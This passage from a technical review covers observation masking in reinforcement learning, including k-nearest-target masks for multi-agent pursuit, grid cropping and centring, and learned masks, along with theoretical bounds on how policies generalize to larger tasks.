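| 20 pursuers, 20 targets | None | Poor, even on tasks within its training range |

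The mask with k = 1 reduces the problem to one pursuer following one target. It performed well at large sizes, but its results varied more at intermediate ones. Two pursuers with the same nearest target can both follow it and leave another target unfollowed, so the outcome depends heavily on the starting positions. With k = 4, the pursuers have a choice of targets, and the stochastic policy can spread the pursuers out. Within the training range, the unmasked policy did slightly better than the k = 1 mask, so hiding targets helps only on tasks larger than those in training.

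The randomness mattered too. A deterministic version, which always took the highest-valued action, did worse than the k = 1 mask even on tasks with up to four pursuers and four targets.

Even the k = 1 mask did better than graph policy gradients, an earlier method that also trains on small teams and runs on large ones. Hsu and colleagues suspect that the older method failed because its designers assumed that agents could observe everything. The result is therefore weak evidence of how masks compare with graph-based methods designed for limited sensing.

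The policy trained with up to 20 pursuers and 20 targets did badly even within its own training range, which distribution shift cannot explain. Hsu and colleagues trained it until it stopped improving, and conclude that it settled on a poor solution. Its training tasks included 400 combinations of team size and target number, and only 4% of its episodes came from the 16 combinations used to train the policy with the smallest tasks. The shared reward probably also made learning harder, since one pursuer among 20 has little influence on an average over 20 targets. This is evidence that one algorithm from 2020 could not learn the larger task directly, but it does not show that training on larger tasks is generally worse.

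### How closely masked inputs resemble the training inputs

Hsu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the mask bringing the policy back to its training distribution, but their evidence is indirect because they compared returns, not inputs. The explanation is also incomplete, because training included inputs with one target as well as inputs with four, yet k = 4 did better than k = 1. A mask has to keep the input familiar and also keep enough information for a good decision. Varying the amount of information is one way to find out how much is enough. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varies how much recent history a policy receives and tests it on grids larger than the training grid.

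A mask fixes the number of visible targets, but the distances to them depend on density. If targets lie at random on a large map with $\lambda$ targets per square metre, the average distance to the $j$-th nearest is

$$\bar d_j = \frac{\Gamma(j+\tfrac12)}{\Gamma(j)\sqrt{\pi\lambda}},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. Every distance is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$, so making the targets ten times as dense shrinks the distances by a factor of 3.2. The training map had at most four targets in 2,500 square metres. The table shows the averages at that density and at three others.

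| Density | Nearest | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 40 m | 59 m | 74 m | 86 m |
| Same as training | 12.5 m | 18.8 m | 23.4 m | 27.3 m |
| Ten times | 4.0 m | 5.9 m | 7.4 m | 8.6 m |
| 250 times (1,000 targets on the training map) | 0.8 m | 1.2 m | 1.5 m | 1.7 m |

At the training density, the distances to the unmasked targets are similar to those in training, but shorter on average. Two random points on a 50-metre square training map are 26 metres apart on average, while the nearest four targets on a very large map are an average of 20.5 metres away. They are closer because the mask selects the nearest four from many targets, whereas the training map has only four and all of them count, however distant. All the distances are still within the range that occurred in training.

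At ten times the density, the number of visible targets matches training but their distances do not. On the training map, a given target is within 8.6 metres of a pursuer about 9% of the time, but all four are that close less than once in 10,000 cases. Each distance would therefore pass a check against its training range, even though the policy's training data contain almost no cases with all four targets this close.

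Low density creates a more obvious problem, because at one tenth of the training density the third and fourth targets are on average more than 71 metres away, the greatest possible distance on the training map. *Hierarchical Planning for Long-Horizon Multi-Target Tracking Under Target Motion Uncertainty* (2025) found that learned trackers struggled on large maps with sparse targets. A pursuer typically reached the first few targets and then stayed with one while uncertainty about the others grew. The paper suggests a different cause, which is that long journeys between targets make rewards too rare and too delayed to learn from. Either way, a mask that keeps a fixed number of targets would not shorten the journeys.

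These figures are only an illustration, because Hsu and colleagues did not place targets independently of the pursuers. Each target started near a randomly chosen pursuer, so many pursuers had one within 10 metres. The chance that no target starts around a given pursuer is 32% with four of each and 37% with 1,000 of each. The starting conditions near a pursuer therefore hardly changed with the size of the task, which favours a mask that relies on local conditions staying the same. The experiments support the claim about the training distribution at constant density, but Hsu and colleagues did not test it under crowding.

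A mask also does not control the uncertainty input, which depends on how often pursuers detect each target, and therefore on the ratio of targets to pursuers. Training covered ratios of up to four targets per pursuer. If 100 pursuers had to track 1,000 targets, many targets would probably go undetected for longer than usual in training, so even the four nearest could have unfamiliar uncertainty values.

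### Dependence on a shared filter

The mask reduces the policy's input, but the system still needs position estimates for the targets to rank them. In the experiments, every pursuer had access to the central filters, which used measurements from all the pursuers. At the training density, the fourth-nearest target is on average 27 metres away, well beyond the 10-metre range of the pursuer's own sensor. Without shared estimates, a pursuer would often have to rank targets on old information. After 10 seconds, a target moving at the top speed of 2 metres per second can be 20 metres from its last measured position, which is more than the average difference in distance between the nearest and fourth-nearest targets.

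The experiments also assumed that the system matches every detection to the right target. This is harder in a crowd, where targets may be close together. Errors occurred even with the shared filters, because the filters did not model how targets bounced off walls.

Hsu and colleagues got worse results when they replaced the Kalman filters with a recurrent network. They suggest that it was hard for a single network to maintain estimates for all the targets at once, whereas each target has its own Kalman filter. As an extension, they propose distributed filtering, in which pursuers exchange estimates without a central store. Masking by distance should make this easier, since a pursuer needs accurate estimates only for targets that might be among its nearest few.

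### Other ways to rank objects

Ranking objects by distance is reasonable when nearby objects matter most, but movement can matter more. *Decentralized Control of Quadrotor Swarms with End-to-end Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) examined the attention weights of drones that had to swap places. Two drones on a collision course assigned each other weights of 0.61 and 0.57. When the researchers set all relative velocities in the input to zero, the weights became nearly equal. A mask that ranked only by distance could have hidden a drone that the network would have weighted most heavily.

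Ranking by urgency takes movement into account. If an obstacle has relative position $p$ and constant relative velocity $v$, the time until it is closest and its distance at that moment are

$$t^{*} = -\frac{p\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}, \qquad d^{*} = \lVert p + t^{*}v\rVert .$$

Suppose one vessel is 10 metres away and moving away, while another is 40 metres away and approaching head-on at 8 metres per second. A mask that keeps only the nearest vessel would hide the second one, which will arrive in 5 seconds. A mask that ignores receding vessels and ranks the rest by $t^{*}$ would keep it. The ranking should also account for $d^{*}$, because a vessel that will soon pass at a safe distance is not urgent.

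The formulas fail for obstacles that turn. Hart, Waltz and Okhrin (2023), in *Two-step dynamic obstacle avoidance*, trained a recurrent network to predict obstacles' paths and computed both quantities from the predictions. Adding these estimates to the input halved the number of collisions. Their agent also sorted obstacles by time to closest approach, while the comparison agent sorted them by distance. Since only their agent received the estimates, the experiment does not show how much the sorting contributed.

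Ranking by uncertainty would select the targets that most need a new measurement. With a shared filter, however, all 1,000 pursuers would get the same ranking and the same four targets. The selected uncertainties would also be more extreme than those in training. If uncertainties were normally distributed, the four highest of 1,000 would average about 2.9 standard deviations above the mean, while the four targets in a training episode would average the mean itself. Ranking by distance avoids this problem at constant density, because adding targets far away does not change which are nearest. A compromise is to rank by uncertainty only among targets within a fixed radius. At the training density, a radius of 30 metres would contain about 4.5 targets on average.

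Some recent systems select by type before they select by distance. *CtrlWAM* (2026), a driving model, excludes vehicles and other road users that move less than 2 metres, then keeps up to eight of the nearest of the rest. This stops parked cars from taking places from moving ones. Such a rule is safe only if the model receives parked cars through another input, since they can still block the road. *Zero-Shot Scalable Resilience in UAV Swarms* (2026), on drones that reconnect a broken network, sets separate quotas of eight active neighbours and three damaged ones, so a common type cannot crowd out a rare one.

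A mask can also be learned, but a learned mask may fail on unfamiliar inputs just as the policy does. *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* reduces this risk by using only two parts of the input to decide whether to keep the link between them, at least in the first layer. This helps because a whole input can be unfamiliar in more ways than a pair of its parts can. When agents trained on 200 levels of each game in a standard collection were tested on 100 unseen levels, the method did better overall than an unmasked policy and a mask computed from the whole image. The levels differ in appearance and layout, so the test does not show how the mask would handle many more objects. A rule such as "keep the four nearest objects" needs no training and works the same way for any number of objects, though the nearest objects are not always the ones that matter.

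### When the visible set changes

Objects enter and leave the visible set as they move, which makes the policy's input jump. If the fourth- and fifth-nearest targets are on opposite sides of a pursuer and swap ranks, the bearing of one visible target changes suddenly from left to right. This flicker is worst with k = 1. A pursuer between two targets at 15.0 and 15.1 metres may turn towards one, then start to turn back because a small estimation error makes the other visible instead at the next step. The pursuer needs 4 seconds for a half-turn at its fastest turning rate, so repeated switching wastes a lot of time.

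A simple remedy is to replace a visible target only when a hidden one is closer by some margin, such as 2 metres. This needs no retraining and prevents small estimation errors from causing a switch. However, the visible targets are then not always the nearest, and a large margin could keep an important target hidden.

Flicker is more serious in safety guarantees, which often rely on quantities changing smoothly. *GCBF+* (2024) deals with it in a method for preventing collisions among robots. The method learns a control barrier function, $h$, which indicates whether a robot's situation is safe, and a policy that keeps it from falling below zero. The function can take the form

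$$h = \xi_1\!\left(\sum_{j} w(x_i,x_j)\,\xi_2(x_i,x_j)\right),$$

where $x_i$ is the state of the robot, $x_j$ is the state of a neighbour, and $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ are learned functions. The weight $w$ falls smoothly to zero at the sensing radius $R$, and so does its slope. One function with this property is $w = (1-d^2/R^2)^2$ for a neighbour at distance $d$. It equals 0.56 at half the radius, 0.04 at nine tenths of it and zero at the edge.

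The mask in *GCBF+* keeps a fixed number of nearest neighbours, large enough to include all those that can fit inside the sensing radius without colliding. As long as the robots are safe, a neighbour can therefore enter or leave the visible set only at the sensing radius, where its weight is zero. The paper proves that a function satisfying these conditions can certify safety for any number of robots. In the experiments, policies trained with 8 robots worked with more than 1,000.

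The pursuers' targets have no minimum spacing, so a mask with k = 4 can drop a target no matter how close it is. Setting $R$ at each step to the distance of the fifth-nearest target would still bring a target's weight to zero just before it left the visible set. However, the policy would have to be trained with the same weighting, which loses the advantage of adding a mask to a finished policy.

If a network has fixed input slots ordered by distance, two visible objects that swap ranks also swap slots, and twelve of the pursuer's input numbers change at once even though the same targets remain visible. A set encoder avoids this because it ignores order. Sorting can help during training, though. *Scalable Neighborhood-Based Multi-Agent Actor-Critic* (2026) suggests that agents in a chasing game benefited because the first slot always held the nearest agent, so they did not have to work out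 which one was closest.

### Later tests of limited views

Route planning provides a more direct test of a mask added only at deployment. *BQ-NCO* (2023) trained a policy to imitate near-optimal routes on problems with 100 stops, then ran it on problems with 1,000. At each step, the mask hid all but the stops nearest the vehicle. The policy could not choose a hidden stop as its next destination, so the mask restricted its actions as well as its observations. The table shows how much longer the routes were than a reference solution, and the total running time on the test problems.

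| Stops visible | Shortest tour: excess | Time | Limited vehicle capacity: excess | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All remaining stops | 2.14% | 14 min | 6.28% | 15 min |
| Nearest 500 | 2.09% | 7 min | 6.33% | 10 min |
| Nearest 250 | 2.29% | 2 min | 5.88% | 2 min |

The mask made the policy about seven times as fast, with little effect on the routes. It had less room to improve them than in the tracking experiments, because the unmasked policy already did well on 1,000 stops. This may be because the policy was trained on sections of routes with 4 to 100 stops, which exposed it to many sizes and arrangements. The mask improved quality more clearly when the planner kept 16 candidate routes open at each step instead of one. For vehicles with limited capacity, it then cut the excess from 3.66% to 2.55% and the running time from 5.4 hours to 38 minutes.

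Even with these masks, the policy received at least 250 stops, two and a half times as many as in training. *BQ-NCO* also points out that the ranking need not use distance. For example, if the task is to choose items to pack into a limited space, a mask could keep those with the highest ratio of value to weight.

Changing the sensing radius is another way to test how hiding objects affects a trained policy. *Coverage Control in Multi-Robot Systems via Graph Neural Networks* (2021) trained controllers at four sensing radii for robots that spread out over an area, then tested each controller at the other radii. The controllers generally did best at their training radius, but they tolerated a smaller radius better than a larger one. This suggests that removing neighbours from a policy's input tends to do less harm than adding them.

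Policies can also learn to cope with missing objects. *MaskMA* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) trained a policy for teams of game units by imitating expert play on 11 maps, with some of the attention between units randomly blocked. When each unit's attention at deployment covered only the units around it, the policy won 77.8% of its games on 60 unseen maps, compared with 79.7% when attention covered every unit. On maps with more than 20 units, the policy won slightly more often with restricted attention (79.5% compared with 79.0%), but the difference is well within the variation between runs. Unlike the pursuers' policy, this one was trained on incomplete inputs throughout, so the result does not show how a policy without such training would perform.

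Other systems apply the same limit in training and in use. Ourari, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Nearest-Neighbor-based Collision Avoidance for Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning*, let each drone observe only its nearest neighbour. In a delivery task on a circle of fixed size, packages collected per drone fell from 15.25 with four drones to 4.14 with 14, as the drones increasingly got in each other's way. With two established hand-designed methods, the number fell from 1.5 to 0 and from 3 to 0.25. Observing one neighbour was enough to avoid collisions here, whereas the pursuers benefited from seeing four targets because they had to choose between them.

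In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a driving policy gives each vehicle information about only the 31 closest others within 50 metres. Zeros fill any unused places, so the number of inputs stays at 1,124. In light traffic, the radius determines which vehicles are visible. Above about one vehicle per 250 square metres, the limit of 31 does, and the visible vehicles get closer together as traffic becomes denser.

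## Training on a cropped or masked view from the start

A policy can be given the same cropped or masked view in training and in deployment, so that it cannot learn to rely on anything the view leaves out. If the mask is added only at deployment, a policy trained on full observations may already rely on information that the mask removes.

Training with the mask also removes a mismatch from the pursuer example, where the four nearest of 1,000 targets were closer on average than the four in a training episode. If training episodes had 20 targets and the mask hid all but the nearest four, the policy would learn from similarly selected inputs. However, any change to the mask requires retraining the policy.

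### Centring, cropping, padding and rotation

Much of the research uses games and mazes on grids. An illustrative map has five rows, numbered from the top, and five columns, numbered from the left. The agent is in row 3, column 5, at the right edge, and faces left. A key is in front of it in row 3, column 4. An enemy is in row 2, column 5, and a door is in row 1, column 1.

Centring describes each object by its offset from the agent. The key is one cell left, the enemy is one cell up, and the door is four cells left and two up. If the same arrangement occurred elsewhere on a larger map, the offsets would not change.

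A crop then keeps only a window around the agent. A window of radius $\rho$ has $2\rho+1$ cells on each side, so a radius of 1 gives three by three. Here part of the window lies beyond the edge of the map, and padding fills the gap:

| | Column 4 | Column 5 | Off the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 2 | floor | enemy | padding |
| Row 3 | key | agent | padding |
| Row 4 | floor | floor | padding |

A 3×3 crop centred on the agent has nine cells however large the map is. Every visible object is at most one row or column away, so a more distant door is hidden. The crop limits distances, but in a crowded area it can still contain more objects than it did in training. A mask that keeps only the k nearest objects limits their number.

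Rotation turns the view so that the agent always faces up. In the example, a quarter turn clockwise puts the key above the agent, the enemy to its right and the padding along the bottom. The software then has to rotate the chosen action back, so if the policy outputs "up", the agent moves left on the real map.

### What centring does without a crop

Centring also works for a list of objects. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, replace each object's position $p_i$ by

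$$\tilde p_i = R(-\varphi)\,(p_i - p_{\text{anchor}}),$$

where the anchor is usually the agent, $\varphi$ is the direction it faces and $R$ is a rotation. They convert velocities in a similar way. If every object shifts or turns together, the policy's input stays exactly the same.

For agents trained on 13 Atari games, relative coordinates raised the score of an attention-based policy from 0.54 to 1.10 and that of a multilayer perceptron from 0.62 to 0.77, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human level. Shifting the whole scene within the frame reduced the attention-based policy's performance by 50% with absolute coordinates and by about 1% with relative coordinates.

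The attention-based policy's score rose from about 10,800 to 213,500 in the game Asterix, but fell from 18 to 13 in Pong, possibly because absolute position matters in Pong.

Relative coordinates also helped when the researchers altered the games, for example by moving the ice floes in Frostbite. Across ten such variants, the attention-based policy lost 4% of its performance with relative coordinates and 30% with absolute coordinates. But on another level of Ms. Pac-Man, the score of the policy with relative coordinates fell from 2,449 to 214.

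A second test used a simple chasing game, in which the agent had to catch one target among moving distractors. The policy with relative coordinates, trained with five distractors, made 22.4 catches per episode with five and 22.5 with ten in the same arena. Its performance therefore held up with more objects and a higher density without any mask, although the total number of objects rose only from 9 to 14. The policy with absolute coordinates made only 1.8 catches with five distractors, so it had hardly learned the game.

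Performance depended on which object served as the anchor. The policy made 20.7 catches with the target as the anchor, 1.4 with a fixed landmark, and 0.7 with a distractor. Coordinates relative to a landmark also stay the same when the whole scene shifts, so this property alone cannot explain the gain. The policy benefited from having the scene described from the position of an object that mattered to the decision.

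Centring does not limit how far away an object can be, however. The maximum is 15 columns on a map 16 cells wide, but 31 columns on a map 32 cells wide. Cropping removes these unfamiliar offsets.

### Tests on new game levels

*Rotation, Translation, and Cropping for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Ye, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) is an early comparison of all three changes. Its agents learned to play simplified versions of arcade games from images. In Zelda, the agent has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding enemies. In Boulderdash, it has to collect ten diamonds and reach an exit, and in Solarfox it has to collect every diamond while constantly moving. The researchers trained agents on five levels of each game and tested them on 45 or 50 others. They also built a simple Zelda without walls or enemies, in which the key and door were always to the left in training and always to the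 right in the test.

The table shows the percentage of test games won, averaged over three trained policies.

| View | Simple Zelda | Zelda | Boulderdash | Solarfox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole map | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 49.0 |
| Rotated | 70.5 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Centred | 3.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 86.1 |
| Centred and rotated | 49.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 55.1 |
| Centred and cropped | 14.9 | 5.2 | 0.8 | 90.7 |
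| All three | 62.9 | 22.0 | 1.0 | 86.4 |

In Zelda, no single change was enough, and the policy with all three changes still won far fewer test games than training games (22.0% against 65.7%). In Solarfox, centring accounted for most of the gain. Rotation alone cut wins to 1.5%, and Ye and colleagues suggest it made the relative positions of objects harder to work out. One likely reason is that, without centring, the avatar's position in the image jumps whenever the avatar turns.

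In Boulderdash, the best policy won only 30% of its games even on the training levels. The image did not show how many diamonds the agent had collected, so the agent could not tell when to head for the exit. No choice of window can fix this, but a counter or some memory might have helped.

A restricted view can still contain clues to information it is meant to hide. In simple Zelda, rotation should have hidden which way was left on the original map, but the avatar's picture rotated too, and its pixels revealed the original direction. The policies used this to memorise the answer. Ye and colleagues replaced the avatar with a plain square, which improved test results in every experiment. They also randomised the avatar's starting direction.

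The network received every view as an image of 84 by 84 pixels, so cropping probably also made each object larger and easier to recognise. This could explain part of the gain.

### Three ways to reduce a grid

*CROP* (Altmann, Ritz and colleagues, 2023) compared three hand-written reductions. The radius variant keeps a five-by-five-cell window and pads it with walls. The action variant keeps only the cells the agent could enter next, which makes four cells for an agent that moves up, down, left or right. The object variant drops the grid and lists the offsets to the nearest cells of each type, such as the nearest hole and wall.

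Altmann and colleagues first tested policies on a grid of seven by nine cells with holes in the floor. Reaching the goal earned 50 points, each step cost 1, and falling into a hole cost 50 and ended the episode. They trained the policies on one layout and then moved the holes. The policies with a full view walked into a hole and scored no more than −50. Those with any of the three reduced views took the shortest safe path and scored above 38. The radius and object variants also needed half as many training steps as the full view.

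The five-by-five window did not show the goal at the start. The policy could still reach the goal, probably because only the holes had moved and it had learned the goal's general direction.

The researchers then used random mazes. After training on 100 mazes of 7 by 7 cells, policies with any of the three reduced views achieved a return of about 40 on an unseen maze, close to the best possible. The full-view policy also did well on the unseen maze at first, but after 200,000 training steps its return there had dropped almost to the minimum of −100, even though it had nearly mastered the training mazes. In 11-by-11 mazes, only the radius variant learned well from 100 training mazes, and its return on an unseen maze was about 20. With a single training maze of that size, the action variant transferred best, and the object variant showed signs of overfitting.

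The training and test mazes were always the same size, so these results show robustness to new layouts, not to larger mazes. The three variants would probably respond differently to a larger maze. The radius and action inputs would contain the same kinds of cells as before, while the object variant could list a goal much farther away than any in training. None of the three inputs would include information about how to search a larger area.

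### A direct test on larger maps

In *Scaling, Control and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Level Generators*, Earle, Jiang and Togelius (2024) trained agents with observation windows of different sizes on maps of 16 by 16 cells and tested them on maps up to twice as wide. Each agent designs a game level by visiting every cell of a grid in turn and deciding what to put there. In the maze task, the reward rises as the path from the player to the door gets longer and as separate areas join up. The table shows mean rewards, which are comparable only within a column because a larger map has room for longer paths.

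| Window | 16×16 map (training size) | 24×24 map | 32×32 map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 | 22.5 | 44.6 | 59.1 |
| 16×16 | 48.2 | 39.5 | 20.1 |
| 24×24 | 41.9 | 18.6 | 0.4 |
| 31×31 (whole training map) | 51.4 | −10.2 | −14.7 |

The smallest window did worst on maps of the training size and best on both larger maps. In a second task, designing dungeons with a set path length, the differences were much smaller. A 3×3-cell window beat the widest one by 11% on the largest map, or by 19% when both networks had a similar number of weights.

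Earle and colleagues attribute the failure of wide windows to padding. A centred window needs 31 by 31 cells to show all of a 16-by-16 map from any position. Padding then always fills 705 of the 961 cells, or 73%, and its arrangement reveals the agent's exact coordinates. A policy can use these coordinates to build one memorised level. On a 32-by-32 map, padding fills only 43% of the same window on average, and none of it when the agent is near the middle. In a three-by-three window, padding averages 8% on the smaller map and 4% on the larger one. Centring a view therefore does not hide the agent's position if the view is wide enough to include the map's edges.

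Training on maps of random shapes up to 16 by 16 did not solve the problem. The widest window still scored −16.1 on the largest square maps, while the 8 by 8 window scored 30.5. The 8 by 8 window had scored 59.1 when trained only on square maps, and the researchers attribute the drop to too little training for so many shapes.

Dividing the work among several agents can have a similar effect to narrowing the view. In *Video Game Level Design as a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Problem* (Earle, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), up to three agents with one shared policy edit the same map. With the total number of actions held equal, three agents did about as well as one at the training size. On maps of random shapes up to 32 cells wide, three agents earned a reward of 41.5, compared with 16.0 for one agent. Earle and colleagues argue that each agent learned a more local way of designing.

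### Position compared with distance

In *Before We Adapt*, Mesbah and Wu (2026) tested whether adding local information helps on its own or only if the policy also loses the global information. They used world models, which are networks that learn to predict the result of each action. They trained two types in one room of 13 by 13 cells for 100,000 steps, then tested them without further training in other rooms with the same rules of movement.

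One input consisted of the agent's global position and direction. Another replaced the position with four distances, to the nearest obstacle or wall in front, behind, left and right. A third combined the two. The measure was

$$G = \log_{10}\frac{E_{\text{new}}}{E_{\text{train}}},$$

where $E$ is the prediction error, so a value of 1 means ten times the average training error.

With position inputs, errors grew as the agent moved farther outside the training range. With distance inputs, errors stayed much more stable, and the combined input fell in between. Some rooms also had a different layout, so Mesbah and Wu ran another test in which they shifted the original room by 26 or 39 cells and changed nothing else. The ranking was the same. Distance inputs have an obvious advantage in this test because a pure shift leaves them unchanged, and Mesbah and Wu describe them as an optimistic reference.

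Rescaling the coordinates does not prevent the shift. The position inputs ran from −1 to 1 over 156 cells, so the training room covered only about 0.17 of that scale, and a shift of 26 cells changed every value by 0.33. The shifted values were all within the permitted range, but the model had never received them in training.

The result for the combined input suggests that adding a local view is not enough if the network can still use its global position. But the study measured prediction errors, not returns, so it does not show how much worse an agent would act.

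### Learning what to hide

A designer who writes the view by hand must know which inputs matter. Alternatively, a network can learn to compute a mask $M(s)$ from the observation $s$. The policy then receives only the masked observation, as in $\pi(M(s)\odot s)$, where $\odot$ multiplies each input by its mask value. The main drawback is that the mask network, like the policy, may fail on observations unlike those in training.

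*Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* reduces this risk by masking the links between parts of an image, with each first-layer decision based on only two parts. For parts $i$ and $j$, the network computes a probability of keeping the link,

$$P(\text{keep}_{ij}) = \sigma(q_i\cdot k_j + \beta),$$

where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are learned vectors, $\beta$ is a constant and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. It then draws a yes or no for each link. A training penalty pushes the share of surviving paths through all the attention layers towards a target, set at 5% in the main experiments. Later layers can combine information from more than two parts, but the earlier masks have already thinned it out.

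The method's advantage on unseen game levels varied widely between games. The table shows returns on unseen levels for three of the ten games, with returns on training levels in brackets.

| Game | No mask | Mask computed from whole image | Mask computed from pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodgeball | 3.9 (5.3) | 4.9 (6.8) | 11.0 (13.2) |
| Chaser | 2.7 (3.2) | 2.3 (2.3) | 8.7 (9.3) |
| Maze | 4.9 (5.8) | 4.5 (6.3) | 5.4 (9.8) |

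The mask computed from the whole image did worse on unseen levels than no mask in six of the ten games, which supports the objection. The mask computed from pairs beat both alternatives in all ten, but its returns on the training levels were also higher, so much of the improvement came from learning the games better. In the maze game, the gap between training and unseen levels was larger with a mask (4.4) than without one (0.9). According to the paper, little benefit was expected there because finding a route through a maze requires almost the whole image.

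A simpler reply to the objection is to learn one mask and use it for every observation, so that an unfamiliar observation cannot change it. *A Simple Baseline for Learning Approximate State Abstractions in Factored State Spaces* (Senapati and Hanna, 2026) does this by multiplying each input by its own learned weight between 0 and 1. All the weights start at 0.5, and ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts them without any extra penalty.

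The researchers added 40 irrelevant inputs to 12 simulated control tasks, such as walking and swimming. Half were random noise and half depended on the agent's actions. With the mask, three standard algorithms recovered much of the performance they had lost to the irrelevant inputs. With one algorithm, the fixed mask did better than a mask computed from each observation, and with another the two did about equally well. In an easy reaching task, all but two of the fixed mask's weights ended near 0 or 1, but in a harder swimming task many stayed in between, so the mask did not cleanly separate the relevant inputs from the irrelevant ones.

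Irrelevant inputs slow learning even when data are unlimited. Senapati and Hanna show this for a model that learns $y = mx + c$ but also receives an irrelevant input $d$, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If the model's weights start at zero, the first update gives $d$ a weight half as large as the change in the constant term, because the average of $d$ is not zero and can stand in for part of $c$. Later updates have to remove this weight. A learned mask tends to shrink $d$ while its contribution to the output is too large.

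### Hand-written and learned masks on larger tasks

None of the tests of learned masks increased the number of objects. How each kind of mask would respond follows partly from its design:

| Mask | What decides whether an object stays visible | Likely effect of ten times as many objects |
|---|---|---|
| k nearest | Its rank by distance | Same number visible |
| Crop | Whether it is inside the window | Same number at constant density, ten times as many on the original map |
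| Learned from the whole input | A network that receives everything | Unpredictable |
| Learned from pairs | A network that compares two objects | About ten times as many links from each object, if the new objects resemble the old |
| Learned and fixed | One weight per input | No trained weights for the extra inputs |

The mask learned from pairs slows the spread of attention as the number of objects grows, but doesn't stop it. If it keeps 5% of the links from each object, that is 5 links among 100 objects but 50 among 1,000. A fixed mask can remove an input that never matters, such as the colour of a wall, but not a target that matters only when it is close.

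Another problem with learned masks is that reward trains them to remove information that is useless on small tasks, which may differ from the information that will be unfamiliar on large ones. In a single room, an agent's global position reliably indicates where the walls are, so training doesn't discourage using it. One of the world models that Mesbah and Wu tested learned its own internal representation, which did not reliably discard position either. A designer who knows that the map will grow can leave the coordinates out.

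## Deciding how much the policy should still see

Every mask has a setting for how much it leaves visible, such as k or the width of a crop. If the view is too small, situations that call for different actions give the policy the same input, and training can't make it act well in all of them. If the view is too large, bigger tasks produce inputs that never occurred in training. In the tracking experiments, k = 4 beat k = 1, so the smallest view isn't always best. Several theorems describe parts of this trade-off, but their constants are too loose to give a value for k, so developers still have to find it by experiment.

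### How the number of abstract states affects the loss

An abstract state is a group of situations that the policy treats as the same. A mask creates such groups because situations that differ only in their hidden objects produce the same input. The number of groups rises steeply with k, the number of visible targets. If software rounds each target's features to one of 100 combinations and the order of the targets doesn't matter, there are 100 possible inputs with one visible target, 5,050 with two, 171,700 with three and about 4.4 million with four.

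In *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Mustakim and Lehnert bound the return that an agent loses on a large task when it has learned its policy on a small one. A function $\phi$ assigns each history of observations and actions to an abstract state. Both tasks follow the same rules and differ only in where the agent starts, but they may have no starting state in common. If $\pi^*$ is the best policy for the large task and $\pi^\phi$ is the best policy for the abstract version of the small task, then

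$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi^\phi) \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{d}\Big[\underbrace{\lVert\varepsilon_r^{\phi}\rVert_d+\tfrac{\gamma}{2}V_{\max}\lVert\varepsilon_p^{\phi}\rVert_d}_{\text{error from grouping}}+\underbrace{\lVert\varepsilon_r^{\text{OOD}}\rVert_d+\tfrac{\gamma}{2}V_{\max}\lVert\varepsilon_p^{\text{OOD}}\rVert_d}_{\text{error from the change of task}}\Big].$$

Here $J$ is the expected return on the large task and $V_{\max}$ is the highest possible return. The subscript $r$ marks errors in rewards and $p$ marks errors in the probabilities of the next state. The grouping errors measure how far a situation's true rewards and transitions are from those of its abstract state. The errors marked OOD, for "out of distribution", measure how far the abstract states' rewards and transitions differ between the small task and the large one. The sum has one part for each of the two policies, and $d$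 is how often that policy visits each situation on the large task. (For the OOD terms, $d$ is the total for each abstract state.)

Because each error is an average weighted by $d$, mistakes in rarely visited situations add little to the bound, which allows very coarse groupings. For an agent that walks down a long corridor to a goal, two abstract states are enough, one for the goal and one for everywhere else. This grouping predicts the next step badly only beside the goal, and the agent passes that spot once, however long the corridor is. A bound based on the worst error anywhere would rule this grouping out. The drawback of the weighting is that the quality of a grouping depends on the policy. For an agent that always walked away from the goal, a single abstract state would look as good as two.

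The bound is loose when the discount is close to 1. For example, with a discount of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 10, so no policy can lose more than 10. Transition error is measured on a scale from 0 to 2, and an average error of $\varepsilon$ under both policies adds $90\varepsilon$ to the bound. The bound is therefore uninformative once $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.11.

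### Four sources of error

Mustakim and Lehnert distinguish four types of error that can lead an agent to choose a worse action on the large task. The table illustrates them with pursuer examples.

| Type | Cause | Example with pursuers | Effect of a larger view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Situations that need different actions share an abstract state | With k = 1, the policy has no information about a second target that it could follow instead | Reduces the error |
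| 2 | Training is too short to learn about every abstract state | Training with up to 20 targets produces far more combinations than training with up to four | Increases the error |
| 3 | The large task leads to abstract states that were rare or absent in training | The unmasked policy receives 1,000 targets | Usually increases the error |
| 4 | The same abstract state has different consequences on the two tasks | Hidden targets can come into view among 1,000, but not in training with at most four targets and k = 4 | Depends on the task |

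More training on the small task does not remove a type 4 error, because the consequences that matter never occur in that task. This limits masking in general, since a mask can make every input look familiar and still leave the policy wrong about what will happen next.

The paper also estimates how the total loss depends on the number of abstract states. With $N$ abstract states, $A$ actions and $T$ training steps, the loss is at most proportional to

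$$\frac{1}{N^{A}} + \frac{T}{T+N-1}\,\varepsilon + \frac{N-1}{T+N-1} + B,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is now the error in abstract states that the agent has learned well and $B$ covers type 4. The first term is the grouping error, which falls as $N$ grows. The third term reflects unfamiliar abstract states and rises with $N$, so the total follows a U-shaped curve.

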